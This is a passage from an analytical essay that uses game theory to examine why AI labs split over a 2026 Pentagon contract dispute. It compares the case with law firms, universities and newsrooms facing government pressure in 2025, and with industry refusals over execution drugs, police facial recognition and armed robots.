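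**OpenAI may have been in a prisoner's dilemma.** The Pentagon did not regard xAI's model as a full replacement for Claude, so a refusal by both OpenAI and Google could still have mattered. In an assurance game, OpenAI would have had reason to wait for Google's decision. The only known deadline was Anthropic's, and OpenAI could still have signed later if Google did. Instead, it signed about two months before Google, as a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would.

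But OpenAI might have preferred joint refusal and still had reasons not to wait. The Pentagon could have set a private deadline, or OpenAI may have expected Google to sign soon. The first replacement for Claude might also have won more work than the second.

Google's decision doesn't show which of the two games the labs were in, because OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and in either game a lab would sign once its rivals had. Anthropic's decision is more informative. Before 27 February, it might have refused because it expected OpenAI and Google to refuse too. It still held its position after both had signed, so it probably preferred refusing alone to accepting the terms. This evidence is not conclusive, because the department may no longer have been willing to accept Anthropic's signature after the designation.

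**The statements were not binding.** Altman announced a contract about a day after telling staff in a memo that OpenAI shared the red lines. He had never promised to refuse one, and the same memo said he was seeking a deal. The employees' letter did not threaten resignations, and Caitlin Kalinowski is the only person known to have left over OpenAI's contract. Neither the memo nor the letter gave Google much reason to think that OpenAI would turn down a contract.

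A remark by Hegseth also suggests that the other labs had given up little for the red lines. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had "never raised" them. Hegseth had an obvious reason to make Anthropic feel isolated, so his remark is weak evidence. If it was accurate, the other labs had not yet told the customer no, the one step that would have exposed them to retaliation.

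**OpenAI and Anthropic drew different red lines.** On the day OpenAI announced its deal, Hegseth wrote that the department's demand for access for every lawful purpose "has never wavered and will never waver". If that was true, OpenAI's terms met a demand that Anthropic's did not. OpenAI's published clauses tie its limits to existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses even if they were lawful. OpenAI could therefore sign and still say it was keeping its red lines.

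Lin's findings also leave open the possibility that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic and so gave OpenAI terms they would not give Anthropic. Michael's "very close" email suggests that the remaining disagreement was small by 4 March, but the dispute over purchased data showed that a small difference in wording can matter a great deal.

**The penalty for refusing alone was too high.** The timing fits this explanation, since OpenAI announced its contract within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Anthropic's forecast of "multiple billions" gives a rough idea of the scale. If the low end is $2 billion, that is ten times the $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's contract. In the assurance version of the two-lab example, suppose that losing the contract accounts for the 3 points by which signing together beats refusing alone. An extra $2 billion loss is then worth 30 points, which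 widens the gap to 33 and raises the critical belief from 0.6 to 33 / (2 + 33), or about 0.94.

A lab that expected the courts to cancel 90% of the extra loss would need to be only 75% sure that its rival would refuse. OpenAI had to decide before any court had ruled. By the time Google signed, Lin had blocked most of the penalties, but one designation was still in force. So the threat of penalties was probably weaker for Google than for OpenAI, while the pressure from rivals' contracts was stronger.

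The government's lawyers later weakened its threat by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. A penalty gives a lab no reason to sign if the lab will suffer it either way. In February, however, the labs had only Hegseth's ultimatum, under which signing was supposed to prevent the punishment.

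The best-supported explanation for OpenAI's signing is the difference in content, which appears in both Altman's memo and the contract. This difference shows how OpenAI could sign without admitting that it had defected, but not how much it wanted the business or feared the penalty. For Google, the contracts its rivals had already signed probably mattered most. The case did not test the letter's claim cleanly, because Google's position remained unknown and OpenAI's was ambiguous, but it does count against the hope that publicity alone would keep the labs united.

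### What the declarations may have changed

The most visible concession came on 2 March, when OpenAI added two clauses on surveillance, including one on purchased data. Anthropic had made purchased data a public issue by refusing to give way on it, and the employees' letter had drawn attention inside OpenAI to surveillance. Both may have made the original wording harder to defend.

Too much happened at once to tell which pressure worked. Within four days of Amodei's refusal, lawyers, journalists, customers and employees had all criticised or questioned OpenAI's position, and OpenAI may already have wanted clearer wording for its own reasons. xAI can't serve as a comparison because it reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before the letter appeared. Internal messages showing who asked for the clauses, and when, would be much better evidence than the dates.

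Some employees later supported Anthropic in court. A group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March in their personal capacities. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI. Judge Lin cited their brief when she found that the punishment would deter others from speaking. She would probably have reached the same finding without the brief, because the government had not disputed that point.

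## Law firms, universities and newsrooms under government pressure in 2025

In the year before its dispute with the AI labs, the Trump administration pressed competitors in three other fields to accept its terms. Nine large law firms made deals with it in the spring of 2025. That October, nearly every major news organisation refused new Pentagon rules for reporters, and most of the nine universities that were sent a proposed White House agreement publicly declined to sign it.

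| | Law firms | Universities | Newsrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Free legal work and an end to diversity policies | New rules on admissions, tuition and campus politics | Written acknowledgement of limits on seeking information |
| Penalty for refusing | Loss of clearances, access and clients' government contracts | Loss of priority for federal money, loosely defined | Loss of Pentagon passes |
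| Early public refusal | Perkins Coie's lawsuit, 11 March | MIT's letter, 10 October | Several outlets, by 13 October |
| Shared deadline | None | 20 October for comments, 21 November to sign | 14 October |
| Accepted | Nine firms | None of the nine by 21 November | One of 56 outlets in the press association |

### Nine law firms settled and four sued

On 6 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. He later signed similar orders against Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances and restricted their access to federal buildings. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The disclosure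 requirement gave clients a reason to leave, much as the supply-chain risk designation later did for Anthropic's customers. WilmerHale told a court that at least 21 of its 25 largest clients had federal contracts.

Perkins Coie sued over Trump's order against it on 11 March, and a judge blocked part of the order the next day. When Trump signed an order against Paul Weiss on 14 March, the firm's leaders could see that a rival had publicly refused to give in and that a court had helped it. They still settled on 20 March. Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported and agreed to end its diversity policies, and Trump withdrew the order.

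The firm's chairman, Brad Karp, explained the decision in an email to staff. He had hoped other firms would support Paul Weiss. Instead, he wrote, some were "aggressively soliciting our clients" and trying to recruit its lawyers. Clients had said they would leave, and one had already dismissed the firm from a criminal case. Karp thought winning in court would not solve this problem, because clients would still see Paul Weiss as out of favour with the government. His account was self-serving, since he was defending an unpopular deal, and he did not name the rivals. But the weakness he described was real, because nervous clients could still leave even if a judge suspended the order within a day.

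Eight more firms then settled without having received an order.

| Date | Firms | Free legal work promised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Paul Weiss | $40 million |
| 28 March | Skadden | $100 million |
| 1 April | Willkie Farr & Gallagher | $100 million |
| 2 April | Milbank | $100 million |
| 11 April | Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher | $125 million each |
| 11 April | Cadwalader | $100 million |

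In March, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, had sent letters to six of these eight asking about their diversity programmes, so they had some reason to expect trouble. Four of the five firms that did receive an executive order sued. The firms under the heaviest penalties therefore resisted most. They had already suffered some of the damage and could hope that a court would limit the rest, whereas a firm without an order could still avoid all of it by settling.

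Staff tried to change their employers' minds. Rachel Cohen, a junior lawyer at Skadden, organised an open letter asking large firms to take a stand, and more than 1,500 junior lawyers had signed it by 27 March. She also submitted a conditional resignation urging Skadden to fight. The firm locked her out of its systems the same day and settled a week later. In April, Cohen and the law professor Kevin Cope argued in Slate that the firms were in a prisoner's dilemma. They called on law students to boycott the firms that had settled, a penalty that a firm could not escape by settling alongside others.

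On 4 April, more than 500 firms signed a joint court brief supporting Perkins Coie's challenge to the executive order against it. None of the country's 20 largest firms by revenue signed, and a week later five large firms, including Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins, settled with the administration on the same day. The brief made it common knowledge that hundreds of firms objected to the orders against law firms. But Kirkland could learn very little from it about what Latham, a rival that could take its clients, would do. A short list of signatures from direct rivals would have been more useful to either firm than the longer list.

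### What happened to the firms afterwards

All four firms that sued won temporary protection within four days and then won their cases between 2 May and 27 June 2025. States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026) notes that judges repeatedly found the orders unconstitutional. By June 2025, eleven companies, including Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, were reportedly moving work to firms that had not settled. Four well-known partners left Paul Weiss in May to start their own firm.

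These losses don't seem to have seriously harmed the settling firms. Mike Masnick, a journalist who has harshly criticised the deals, reports the legal commentator David Lat's view that they had not turned out so badly for the firms (Masnick, 2026). Masnick adds that it was unclear whether the firms had done much of the free work they promised. The administration gained a less visible benefit, which is that few big firms are involved in the many lawsuits against its policies.

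The firms that fought the orders in court have had to keep litigating. On 2 March 2026, the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals, then reversed itself within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block cited Paul Weiss's deal in their appeal briefs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026). The deal is awkward for the government because a firm that truly endangered national security would not become safe by promising free legal work.

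A three-judge panel heard the appeals on 14 May. The government argues that granting and revoking security clearances is up to the president. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* quotes James Pearce of the Washington Litigation Group, who thought the department's best hope was to revive the security clearance part of the orders or win a dissent from Judge Neomi Rao. According to the article, a ruling was expected within weeks. Rao was later in the majority that upheld one of the designations against Anthropic.

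The department has also tried repeatedly to stop Susman Godfrey from representing the American Bar Association in a separate challenge to the orders. The department argues that the firm's lawyers may have to be witnesses, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*. A firm that refuses the government's demands can win its own case and still spend years on the dispute.

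### Seven universities declined the compact

On 1 October 2025, the White House sent a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education" to nine universities: Arizona, Brown, Dartmouth, MIT, Pennsylvania, Southern California, Texas at Austin, Vanderbilt and Virginia. Signers would freeze tuition for five years, limit foreign students to 15% of undergraduates, stop considering race or sex in admissions, and change or abolish departments that belittled conservative ideas. In return, they could expect priority for some federal money.

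The penalty for refusing to sign was vague. Under the compact, universities were free to follow other values if they chose to "forego federal benefits", which could mean losing a small advantage or most of their research funding. Signing was also risky, because a university could have to return a year's federal money if the Justice Department found that it had broken the terms.

MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, published her refusal on 10 October. She wrote that the compact's premise conflicted with MIT's belief that scientific funding should depend on scientific merit alone. Two days later, Trump invited other universities to sign. This made the offer less attractive to the original nine, because priority for federal money is worth less when every university can have it.

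Brown refused on 15 October, and Pennsylvania and Southern California on the 16th. On the 17th, officials held a joint call with the five universities that had not yet refused and three newly invited ones. Virginia refused that day, Dartmouth on the 18th and Arizona on the 20th, the date by which the White House had asked for comments.

Vanderbilt offered comments without accepting or rejecting the compact. The chair of the University of Texas System's board initially welcomed the invitation, but the Austin campus had not signed by 21 November, the date the White House proposed. New College of Florida, a small public college outside the original nine, volunteered to join.

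The same administration did much better when it pressured universities one at a time. It cancelled $400 million in grants and contracts to Columbia in March 2025, and in July the university agreed to pay $221 million to settle. Brown and Pennsylvania made deals that July to recover frozen money, then refused the compact three months later. Virginia settled federal investigations five days after its refusal. Harvard held out, although the government froze more than $2 billion of its funding, and a district judge ruled in Harvard's favour that September.

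These separate deals are more informative than a comparison between universities and law firms, because Brown and Pennsylvania had much the same leaders, lawyers and values in July as in October. The most obvious difference was that the government had already taken money from them by July, while the compact only implied a threat to do so. The demands also differed, since Brown could promise specific changes in July, while the compact included broad commitments that would have been harder to defend on campus.

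### Newsrooms gave up their Pentagon passes

The Pentagon's October 2025 rules allowed it to treat journalists as security risks and take away their passes if they asked unauthorised staff to disclose classified, or in some cases unclassified, information. Reporters had to sign a form acknowledging the policy by 5 p.m. on 14 October or hand in their passes within a day.

Asking officials for information they have not been authorised to release is a large part of a defence reporter's job. On 13 October, the New York Times, the Associated Press, the conservative channel Newsmax and several other outlets said they would not sign. The next day, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC refused in a joint statement. Fox had employed Hegseth until Trump chose him to run the department. *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026) reports that only one of the 56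 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign. The reporters who refused gave up their passes.

The Pentagon soon announced a new press corps, drawn largely from right-wing outlets, so it was able to fill the briefing room despite the refusal. But the replacements had much smaller audiences, and the reporters who had left could still call their sources.

The New York Times sued the Pentagon in December 2025 over its restrictions on reporters. Judge Paul Friedman blocked some of the restrictions, and in March 2026 he expressed concern that revised rules went further. He ruled in April that the Pentagon was defying an order to restore reporters' access, and in June he halted a requirement that government escorts accompany journalists inside the building. On 16 July, a D.C. Circuit panel sided with the Pentagon on the escorts by 2–1, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in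 place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026). Law360's *Split DC Circ. Halts Block Of DOD Escort Rule* describes the decision as a pause of Friedman's preliminary order, so it did not settle the case.

The panel thought the Pentagon was likely to show that a "generally applicable escort requirement" was not serious enough to count as retaliation. This could matter to any group of refusers, because retaliation is harder to prove when the government makes conditions a little worse for everyone than when it punishes one firm by name. But a general rule also gives no refuser a special reason to give in.

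After the Pentagon dispute, the administration also barred major news outlets from the White House, and a federal judge declined to restore their access immediately, according to Law360's *Media Ban Judge Declines Ruling On TRO, For Now*. Outlets gain little by accepting officials' terms for a press pass if officials can still withdraw it for other reasons.

### Poaching made a law firm's refusal more dangerous

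Publicity alone can't explain why the groups behaved so differently. Perkins Coie and MIT both refused publicly, Perkins five days after the order against it and MIT nine days after receiving the compact. Perkins also had an early court victory to show its rivals.

The consequences of refusing alone differed much more. In the assurance version of the two-lab example, a lab still refuses when a government penalty lowers a lone refuser's payoff from 0 to −3, provided it is confident enough that its rival will refuse too. If the penalty consists of clients moving to the rival that signed, the refuser's payoff again falls to −3, but the signer's rises from 4 to 7. That is more than the 6 it gets from joint refusal, so the labs are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

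Law firms are unusually exposed to this problem because a company can hire new lawyers within days, and a partner who changes firms often brings clients along. Karp's complaint that rivals were approaching both clients and lawyers closely fits the example. By contrast, a university that signed the compact could not easily have taken MIT's students during a term. Most New York Times readers would not cancel their subscriptions because its reporters had lost their desks at the Pentagon.

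The same payoffs can represent the other two groups, with invented values for refusing alone.

| Situation | Payoff from refusing alone | Payoff from signing alone | Confidence needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients move to the signer (law firms) | −3 | 7 | None is enough |
| Only a vague benefit is lost (universities) | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Signing damages the organisation's main work (newsrooms) | 4 | 4 | None needed |

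In the university row, an institution that thinks its rivals equally likely to refuse or sign should refuse. One public refusal can then persuade a more hesitant university to refuse too, particularly if no punishment follows. Brown's letter came five days after MIT's, and the administration announced no penalty against MIT in that time. MIT's example may therefore have changed how much other universities thought refusing would hurt them, as well as their beliefs about one another.

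The newsrooms may not have needed reassurance that their competitors would also refuse the Pentagon's press rules. Newsmax refused even though its audience shares the defense secretary's politics and it could have gained from being one of the few channels left in the building. This suggests that at least some outlets would have refused whatever their competitors did. The five networks' joint statement may have reassured their staff more than it reassured the networks themselves.

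A shared deadline probably helped the newsrooms too, since the Pentagon gave every outlet the same form and the same date. Choices don't have to be simultaneous, though, since the universities refused one after another over ten days. Each order or threat against a law firm started a separate private negotiation, and every new settlement gave the remaining firms more reason to think that more clients might soon consider which firms the government favoured.

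### Legal strength, price and what the later groups had learned

The law firms are strong evidence against another explanation, that groups resist when they have a strong legal case. Nine firms settled, even though the four that sued won every district court ruling and lawyers were better placed than anyone to foresee this. A strong case helps only if the group can survive until the court decides and its customers are willing to wait. When Judge Richard Leon granted WilmerHale temporary protection, he wrote that the firm faced "crippling losses."

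A more serious alternative explanation is that the agreements differed in how much they demanded. The $40 million of work Paul Weiss promised was about 1.5% of its 2024 revenue of roughly $2.6 billion, and the firm could spread it over several years. Some of it would go to uncontroversial causes such as helping veterans. Settling therefore looked like a small sacrifice next to the possible loss of major clients. Under the press rules, reporters would accept limits on their basic work in return for a pass of modest value, and under the compact, universities would make large changes for uncertain benefits. Groups may accept terms that demand little and refuse terms that demand a lot, in which case beliefs about rivals are not needed to explain their choices.

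That account fits the newsrooms well but leaves out part of what happened among the law firms. Karp wrote that he sought other firms' support before settling. If he was telling the truth, a joint stand by the largest firms might have changed his decision, even though his firm gave up little by settling.

The three groups also did not decide independently. By October 2025, universities and newsrooms had seen four law firms win in court, while the firms that settled suffered months of embarrassment. Columbia had accepted a list of conditions in March and still had to pay in July, which suggested that an early concession might not end the government's demands. The later groups might have given in if the administration had approached them first.

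Even the counts are hard to compare. The 56 outlets and nine universities are complete groups, and everyone in each group received the same request. Nobody has published a full list of the law firms that officials threatened or approached, so the figures would miss a firm that quietly refused. Nine settlements could mean that most firms under pressure gave in, or that many more refused and kept silent.

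The AI labs of 2026 had more in common with the law firms. They negotiated separately with one official, a rival could take over the work of any lab that refused, and the penalty for refusing also reached that lab's other customers. But there were only four labs, and replacing a capable model takes months, while a company can replace its lawyers in days. Each lab therefore had more power to obstruct the government than any single law firm did, so although the law firms' settlements are a warning to the labs, they are a poor basis for predicting what the labs will do.

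## Industries that refused one use of their product

AI labs with red lines want to keep selling to the military while refusing certain uses. Makers of execution drugs, facial recognition software and walking robots have tried the same. Each case raises the questions of whether the companies kept their word and whether that stopped the use, because a customer they refuse may find another source.

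### Execution drugs

In 2010, almost every US state that executed prisoners by lethal injection relied on the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, and Hospira was the only American company selling it. Hospira planned to make the drug in Italy, but the Italian authorities would not let the company export it if prisons might use it in executions. Hospira gave up the product in January 2011, which ended the supply to hospitals as well as prisons. The company said that it "could not prevent the drug from being diverted" to prisons, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011).

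Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* predicted that states would follow Oklahoma in switching to another drug, pentobarbital, and many did. Lundbeck, the drug's only American manufacturer, refused to supply prisons but kept supplying patients. From July 2011 it sold pentobarbital only through a specialty pharmacy programme that shipped directly to customers and refused orders from prisons in states carrying out executions, according to Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011).

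*Pfizer blocks the use of its drugs in executions* (Anchorage Daily News, 2016) reports that by May 2016 more than 20 American and European drug companies had restricted the use of their products in executions, some for moral reasons and others for business reasons. Pfizer, which had bought Hospira the year before, then joined them. All 25 approved manufacturers of potential execution drugs had now declared their opposition to this use, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016). Pfizer limited sales of seven drugs to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, who had to agree not to resell them to prisons for executions (Pfizer, 2016).

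The manufacturers have largely held to this, though their controls sometimes fail. In July 2016, Arkansas prison officials bought a Pfizer drug from the distributor McKesson, which later said the officials had misled it about the purpose. McKesson sued in April 2017 and a judge blocked the drug's use, but the state's supreme court lifted the order and Arkansas executed four men that month. The breach came to light too late for the companies to recover the drug.

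Executions continued because states found other sources of the drugs. They first looked abroad, and Nebraska, for example, bought sodium thiopental from India, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Some then turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and don't need federal approval for each product. In 2013, a Texas pharmacy asked the state to return its pentobarbital after the pharmacy's name became public, but the state kept the drug.

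States responded to such pressure by hiding their suppliers. South Carolina, which had executed nobody since 2011, obtained pentobarbital only after passing a secrecy law in 2023. It resumed executions in 2024, as did Utah and Indiana, according to JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024). Secrecy can also raise the price. BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs* describes a 2014 email showing California was trying to buy 200 grams of one drug for $500,000, on condition that nobody disclosed the seller's name.

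Other states changed their execution methods. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used firing squads in 2025. The Intercept (2025) describes these changes as part of a wider trend towards new methods and stricter secrecy.

Secrecy can obstruct outside checks, as recent events in Tennessee show. On 30 September 2026, Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital during a failed execution, according to Associated Press' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026). The governor ordered an outside review and called off the state's other execution planned for the year. In November, the state tried to stop Pike's lawyers from inspecting the drug because this would reveal the supplier, according to ABC News' *State seeks to block Christa Pike's attorneys from inspecting execution drug* (2026).

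The refusals probably delayed some executions. States carried out 46 in 2010, fewer than 30 in every year from 2015 to 2024, and about 48 in 2025. The Death Penalty Information Center's *The Numbers Are In* (2025) gives the last figure, which includes a few executions still scheduled at publication. Juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, so the drug shortage can explain only part of the earlier fall. The effect is clearer in Ohio, where the last execution was in 2018 and Governor Mike DeWine has repeatedly postponed others, citing the difficulty of getting drugs. He also worried that manufacturers might stop selling Ohio the medicines it needed for patients, which gave them leverage over the state.

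The manufacturers had little reason to defect and sell drugs for executions. BioSpace reports that California put the cost of drugs at about $4,193 per execution. At that price, 48 executions would bring in about $200,000, roughly what Pfizer earned every two minutes in 2016. Supplying prisons could also damage a company's reputation and, in Europe, break export rules.

The drug companies' position is like a version of the two-lab example in which the contract is so small that a lone refuser still gets 5 and a lone signer gets only 4, while joint refusal still gives each lab 6 and joint signing 3. Each lab then does better by refusing, whatever its rival does. The drug companies therefore didn't need a declaration to reassure one another, and most acted years before Pfizer did. Their record is weak evidence of whether rivals can jointly turn down a valuable contract, and better evidence of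 how far a determined government will go once every established supplier has refused.

### Police facial recognition

During the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, three large technology companies limited their facial recognition businesses within four days. EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020) reports that IBM acted on Monday 8 June, Amazon on Wednesday and Microsoft on Thursday.

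| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What it left open | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | No more "general purpose" facial recognition software | Custom systems | Won a British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
| Amazon | No police use for one year | Agencies other than police, and everything after a year | Extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments until Congress passes a law | Other agencies and other countries | In 2024, barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition |

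AI Business noticed the gaps in IBM's and Amazon's wording at once. IBM would not say whether "general purpose" left it free to build systems for particular governments. Three years later it signed a contract worth about £55 million with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, for a system to match fingerprints and faces. IBM said this was consistent with its promise. Campaigners disagreed, and the 2020 wording was too vague to show who was right.

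Amazon's choice of "police" rather than "law enforcement" also mattered, because the FBI is clearly a law enforcement agency but arguably not "police". In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. The project's listed purpose was to find things like weapons and nudity in images, so it may not have involved matching faces.

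All three companies faced the same protests that week, and any of them might have acted alone, even though the quick sequence looks like an assurance game, in which each announcement made the next one safer. They also had little police revenue to lose. The only police force publicly known to be using Amazon's Rekognition regularly was a sheriff's office in Oregon.

Amazon said its pause might give Congress time to write rules, Computer Weekly reports. Congress passed no such law that year, and Amazon extended the pause. This counts in Amazon's favour, since it could have quietly let the pause expire.

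Police kept using facial recognition, because they mostly bought it from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. Two weeks after the announcements, the New York Times reported that Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match. The software came from DataWorks Plus, a small contractor that used algorithms from NEC and another specialist, Rank One. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for American police.

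A specialist company with little other business would probably have kept selling to police whatever Amazon and Microsoft did, like an AI lab that never held the same red line as its rivals. The three famous companies kept most of what they had literally promised, but this made little difference to what police could do.

### Armed robots

On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or support others in doing so, according to Fortune (2022). The Robot Report notes that videos had already shown weapons on some of these companies' robots. Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* lists Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot among the models that users had modified without permission.

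The signers also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical safeguards. They said they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing.

Armed robots that look like Unitree's have appeared several times since.

- In autumn 2023, US Marines in California fired a training rocket from a launcher on a robot dog that the defence news site The War Zone identified as a Unitree Go1.
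- In April 2024, the American company Throwflame began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back. The machine closely resembled Unitree's Go2.
- In May 2024, Chinese soldiers showed robot dogs carrying rifles during an exercise with Cambodia. Observers thought these were Unitree machines too. Unitree has said that it doesn't sell to the Chinese military.

None of this shows that Unitree mounted a weapon or knew what the buyers intended, so the company may have kept the first half of its pledge. The second half is harder to assess, because a company that sells to anyone and asks few questions is arguably supporting whatever its customers do. A video can show that somebody armed a robot, but not who sold it or what the seller knew.

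Price probably matters here. Unitree's Go1 went on sale for about $2,700 and Spot for about $74,500. A company that sells fewer, more expensive robots can check each buyer and refuse repairs or software updates to any who break the rules. A cheap robot can pass through several resellers before anyone attaches a gun to it. Armed versions of Spot seem to be rarer than armed Unitree robots, but that may only be because people who want to experiment buy the cheaper machine.

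Customers who want an armed robot can also go to a company that never signed the pledge. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, had shown one with a rifle at a US Army trade exhibition a year before the pledge.

A lab that runs its AI model in its own cloud can still cut off a customer, as Lundbeck could stop a shipment. Once the lab releases the model's weights, it has about as little control over how the model is used as the seller of a cheap robot has over the robot.

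### Industry codes with and without enforcement

These three cases are a small sample, and researchers have studied some industry codes much more systematically. The American chemical industry created one of the best-known codes, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt it. The code required more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, and companies assessed their own progress.

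*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. King and Lenox used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

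King and Lenox found that members of the programme improved no faster than non-members. In one comparison, the yearly rate of reduction after 1989 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. In some of their models, members appeared to improve more slowly relative to similar plants. This effect was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm.

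King and Lenox also found that companies with higher emissions than similar competitors were more likely to join. These companies had the most to gain from looking like everyone else, which the researchers call a "smoke screen". Similarly, a loosely worded AI declaration that nobody checks could especially appeal to a lab that plans to sign a military contract.

The association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear industry's safety body, which twice sent its assessment of a plant to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Labs can't easily copy this for a military red line, because the government that would enforce it is also the customer.

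Responsible Care may have worked better against accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction, although another method gave only 0.66 per 100. An explosion hurts the company that causes it and is hard to hide, so members had their own reasons to follow the safety rules.

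In 2005, Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory, which is the obvious remedy for weak self-assessment. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions on average at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. One plausible reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company had the right management system rather than how much it polluted. An auditor of AI red lines should therefore check for the forbidden use itself, because a certificate that a lab has a review committee would be very weak evidence that the lab is keeping to its red lines.

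Regular contact between competitors can do more to prevent defection than a written code. In December 1927, 14 companies with nearly all of America's cane sugar refining capacity formed the Sugar Institute. Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied detailed notes of its weekly meetings in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*. Members had to announce their prices publicly and give no customer a secret discount, which made cheating easier to see. The Institute didn't set prices or output.

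The refiners' rules could not cover every case, so the refiners used the meetings to decide what the rules meant. A member could explain an unusual sale before the others mistook it for cheating, and an accused company could answer the charge. Some members still cheated, but the others usually responded in a limited way rather than starting a price war, unlike the companies in Green and Porter's model. The arrangement lasted until 1936, when the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the Institute had broken competition law.

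An experiment by Cooper and Kühn, in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, supports the same conclusion. When players could send only a limited set of messages, cooperation rose briefly and then collapsed. When they could chat freely before playing, cooperation fell at first but recovered over time. A single letter, however well drafted, is closer to the limited messages than to free chat.

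Labs that met every week to discuss which contracts to refuse would invite the same kind of lawsuit the refiners faced. It might be safer for an independent body to publish rulings on hypothetical cases, such as whether a missile shield counts as a fully autonomous weapon. Each lab could then decide for itself whether to follow them. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* lists forums for revising the rules as one of three features of codes that work, along with outside pressure and impartial checks.

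### Conditions that recur

Famous cases can give a misleading picture of how often refusals succeed. Suppose 40 industries try to refuse a use and 10 succeed. If journalists cover 8 of the successes but only 3 of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 8 out of 11, or 73%, when the true rate is 25%. Coverage can also favor failures, since an armed robot makes a better story than a robot company that quietly rejects an order. The Sugar Institute's meetings are well documented partly because the government took it to court.

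Companies may also announce refusals mainly when refusing costs them little, so a list of public refusals may contain few where much money was at stake. Nash describes a related problem with industry codes, which tend to appear in industries the public already distrusts. A better study would start with a list of disputed uses and check every company that could supply them, including those that never made a statement.

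Differences between companies within each case are more informative than the number of successes, because the companies faced the same critics at the same time. These differences point to four conditions.

| | Execution drugs | Facial recognition | Armed robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable suppliers | At first, until pharmacies made their own | No | No |
| Control over resale | Good but not perfect | Good when the vendor runs the service | Poor for cheap models |
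| Visible breach | Yes, until states hid their suppliers | Partly | The weapon is visible, the seller's role is not |
| Low revenue at stake | Yes | Yes for the three large companies, no for specialists | Probably for most signers |

Low revenue from a use and control over resale mainly help companies keep their promises to refuse it. Whether the use stops depends much more on how many others can supply the product for it, and that number can grow. In 2010, Hospira was the only American source of sodium thiopental for executions, but a pharmacy that could mix a few doses was enough to replace it.

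A government can hide who supplies it. The Texas pharmacy changed its mind about supplying execution drugs when its name came out, and later secrecy laws protected other suppliers from the same embarrassment. The Pentagon can hide its suppliers more easily than a state prison can, because classified contracts are already secret.

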